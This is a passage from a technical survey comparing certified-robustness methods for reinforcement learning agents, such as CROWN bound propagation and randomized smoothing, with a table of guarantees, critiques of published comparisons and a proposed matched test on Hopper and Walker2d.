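where m is the number of sampled episodes and α the allowed chance of error. Suppose all of 10,000 sampled episodes reach a certain score. At 99% confidence, this correction shows that the undisturbed probability of reaching that score is at least 0.984. Against an adversary with a total budget of 2σ, the guaranteed probability is then 55%. The exact binomial bound gives 91% from the same episodes. The correction of Wang and colleagues covers every possible score at once, while the binomial bound covers only one. But even if the 1% error is shared among 100 different scores, the binomial bound still guarantees 87%.

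Comparisons have to give each method the same computing time because many methods give tighter bounds when they run longer. α-CROWN can take more gradient steps, and smoothing can use more noisy copies of the observation. On Pong, cutting the number of copies from 100 to ten reduced S-DQN's time per step from 0.115 to 0.011 seconds and its score only from 21.0 to 20.6. But the radius certified under Hoeffding's inequality falls from 0.116 to 0.029, even when the vote is unanimous.

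Authors also differ in how they count failed certificates. Suppose a method certifies a range of width 0.1 at nine states and fails at the tenth. Leaving out the failure gives an average width of 0.1, while counting it as the full action range of 2 gives 0.29. In their charts of certified return, Yang and colleagues enter minus infinity where CROWN cannot certify an agent. For earlier smoothed agents on Pong, Sun and colleagues list a guaranteed score of −21, which is vacuous because it is the lowest possible score.

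A program can also return a number when it has no valid bound. At budgets of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005 per step, the published guarantees for the best S-DQN agent on RoadRunner are 21,612, 14,163 and 14,001. Interpolating between the two lowest returns in a sample of 1,000 would produce these figures if the lowest was 14,000. That calculation would never give a result below 14,000, however large the budget. All three budgets exceed 0.0028, the limit for 1,000 episodes, so the correct entry would be "no bound".

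### Which methods can be compared

The table groups the methods by what they guarantee. "Certain" assumes exact arithmetic, and "statistical" means that the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

| Method | Guarantee | Perturbations | Certainty | Cost | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Action range or unchanged action at one state | ℓ∞ or ℓ2, per step | Certain | A few runs of the network | CROWN, branch and bound or Lipschitz bounds on the same network |
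| CROWN, α-CROWN | As for IBP | ℓ∞ or ℓ2, per step | Certain | Up to one backward pass per hidden neuron, repeated for α-CROWN | As for IBP |
| Branch and bound | As for IBP | ℓ∞ or ℓ2, per step | Certain, if it finishes | Can grow exponentially | Any incomplete bound on the same network, whose slack it can reveal |
| Lipschitz networks (SortRL) | Unchanged action at one state | ℓ∞, per step | Certain | One run of the network | IBP or CROWN on the same network |
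| Smoothed votes (S-DQN) | Unchanged action at one state | ℓ2, per step | Statistical | 0.115 s per step on Pong with 100 copies | Averaged Q-values with the same base network, noise and copies |
| Averaged Q-values (CROP) | As for votes | ℓ2, per step | Statistical | 2 to 9 s per state with 10,000 copies | Smoothed votes, on the same terms |
| Median smoothing (S-PPO) | Action range at one state | ℓ2, per step | Statistical | 0.009 s per step on Walker with 100 copies | CROWN applied to the smoothed policy |
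| Tree search (CROP-LoRE) | Lowest return from one start | ℓ2, per step | Statistical | Up to several days | A return bound for the same policy, start and random events |
| Episode smoothing (Kumar and colleagues, CROP-GRE, ReCePS) | Expected return or a percentile | ℓ2 total; ReCePS also covers ℓ1 and changed actions | Statistical | 1,000 to 10,000 episodes | Each other, for the same total budget and measure of return |
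| Model-based bounds (CAROL) | Expected return over a short run | ℓ∞, per step | Statistical, and dependent on the model's error | One set calculation per simulated step and start | Other policies in the same model, over the same number of steps |
| Invariant sets | The system stays in a set | Bounded sensor errors, if the proof includes them | Certain for the given model | Grows quickly with the number of state variables | Other sets for the same controller and model |

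Averaging Q-values and voting can choose different actions from the same noisy copies, so they can be compared fairly only as complete agents.

### The published comparisons

Mu and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They test ReCePS against the method of Kumar and colleagues in the same setting, with the same total ℓ2 budget and 99% confidence for both, and they plot an attack result beside the bounds. They also report computing times. On Cartpole, ReCePS took 0.016 seconds per budget and the older method 0.039. On Freeway, both took about 0.03 seconds. (These times evidently leave out the 10,000 sampled episodes.)

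The comparison may favour ReCePS because Mu and colleagues tuned a parameter of its bound to get the best certificate. If they chose it by comparing bounds from the final sample, they should have divided the 1% chance of error among the settings they tried. With ten settings, this would make the correction for sampling about 20% larger.

They also find the return bound of Wu and colleagues much weaker, and suggest this may be because it focuses on per-step perturbations. Over 500 steps, a budget of ε per step allows an ℓ2 total of about 22ε, so a per-step budget allows a much larger attack than an episode budget of the same size. Converting both to totals would remove that difference, but the older bound would still be looser because of the formula it uses for the expectation.

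Yang and colleagues use the same verifier, learned models and budget to compare CAROL with SA-PPO and RADIAL. They divide each guaranteed return by the number of steps to put runs of different lengths on one scale. This is a fair test of which training method produces policies that CROWN can certify over several steps. It does not show whether CROWN is tighter than other bounding methods, because they used only CROWN for the final certificates.

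The guaranteed return always stayed below the return under attack, and they take this as a sign that their bound is correct. A violation would have disproved the bound, but a miscalculated bound could also pass this check if it is loose enough.

They also describe the attack model of Kumar and colleagues as weaker than their own, because random noise smooths the perturbation. But the agent adds that noise as part of its policy, and the adversary can still choose any perturbation within its budget. The adversary is weaker because it can't predict the noise and its budget doesn't renew at each step.

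Sun and colleagues compare whole agents, so their certified radii don't isolate the effect of the bound. Their overview is also too strict in listing SA-DQN, SA-PPO and RADIAL as having no robustness guarantee. Those agents lack a guarantee of the smoothing type, but Zhang and colleagues published action certification rates for SA-DQN and certified action ranges for SA-DDPG.

None of these comparisons applies bound propagation and smoothing to the same continuous-control policy, so the published figures allow only a rough comparison between different policies. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 on Hopper fits into an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25, and one of 0.05 on Walker2d fits into an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.21. Multiplying ADIV by twice the ℓ2 radius gives an approximate diagonal for the certified box, which can be compared with the diagonals from the weights.

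| Robot and method | Ordinary agent | Steadiest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, bounds from the weights (DDPG) | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Hopper, smoothing (PPO) | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| Walker2d, bounds from the weights (DDPG) | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Walker2d, smoothing (PPO) | 2.1 | 0.46 |

For ordinary agents, bound propagation and smoothing give boxes of similar size. For the steadiest agents, bound propagation gives much smaller boxes. The agents and the measurements also differ, so this gap doesn't show that bound propagation is tighter on steady policies. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DDPG to have narrow bounds, so its policy may react less than the S-PPO policy does. The smoothing bounds must also cover the whole ℓ2 ball, which includes many changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. And DDPG's actions lie between −1 and 1, while the PPO figures probably include raw outputs outside that range.

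### A test on one policy

For a direct comparison, CROWN has to bound the smoothed policy instead of the base network. Once an S-PPO agent has drawn its noise, its action is the median of 100 ordinary network outputs, each computed at a known distance from the observation. CROWN can find a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each of these outputs. Lowering some numbers in a list can't raise their median, so

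median of all lᵢ ≤ action ≤ median of all uᵢ

This range is certain for that draw of noise, even if the adversary knows the draw. The same idea works for votes. If CROWN proves that more than half of the copies keep voting for one action, the agent's action can't change.

For the car that steers by 10 × (3 − d) degrees, an error of 0.1 m moves every copy's angle by at most 1°, so the median also moves by at most 1° either way. CROWN therefore gives a range 2° wide, while the percentiles from 100 copies give one 3.2° wide. The percentiles could easily give the narrower range for a deep network trained without bounds, because CROWN's range for each copy might cover most of the steering range while the noisy outputs stay close together.

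Hopper and Walker2d would suit a first test, since their policies are small and converting between norms loosens the bounds only slightly. Testers could compare four kinds of agent: ordinary PPO, SA-PPO trained with SGLD, SA-PPO trained with the convex relaxation, and S-PPO. They should smooth all of them with the same σ and certify every training run instead of a selected one. Both methods should use the same states, recorded while the smoothed policy acts without an attack.

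The budgets should include ℓ2 balls and the ℓ∞ balls that fit inside them. On Hopper, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.075. Neither method needs to convert the ℓ2 budgets. For the ℓ∞ budgets, the smoothing range stays the same and CROWN's can narrow, so the results would show how much tightness smoothing loses by covering the larger ball.

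Testers should clip both ends of each certified range to the allowed actions, then report its width as a percentage of the full action range for each output and perturbation budget. A failed certificate counts as 100%. The bounds from randomized smoothing should hold jointly for all outputs and states at 95% confidence, to keep one unlucky sample from skewing the comparison.

The results should include the range that attacks reached at each state beside the certified range. The attacks should include both ordinary ones and ones adapted to the smoothing noise. Sun and colleagues found that the adapted attack was far stronger than the ordinary one against DQN, but that the two differed little against PPO. On Walker, for example, an S-PPO agent scored 4,386 under the ordinary MAD attack, 4,637 under the adapted one, and 4,552 without an attack. However, these scores don't measure how far the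 attacks moved the agent's actions.

Suppose attacks move a joint over 5% of its range, smoothing certifies 12%, and CROWN certifies 20%. CROWN's slack is then between 8 and 15 percentage points, and smoothing's is at most 7. Smoothing might certify a narrower range with 10,000 copies instead of 100, and α-CROWN might narrow CROWN's range. Testers should therefore measure each method's computing time per decision on the same machine, list the time for acting separately from the time for certifying, and plot width against time.
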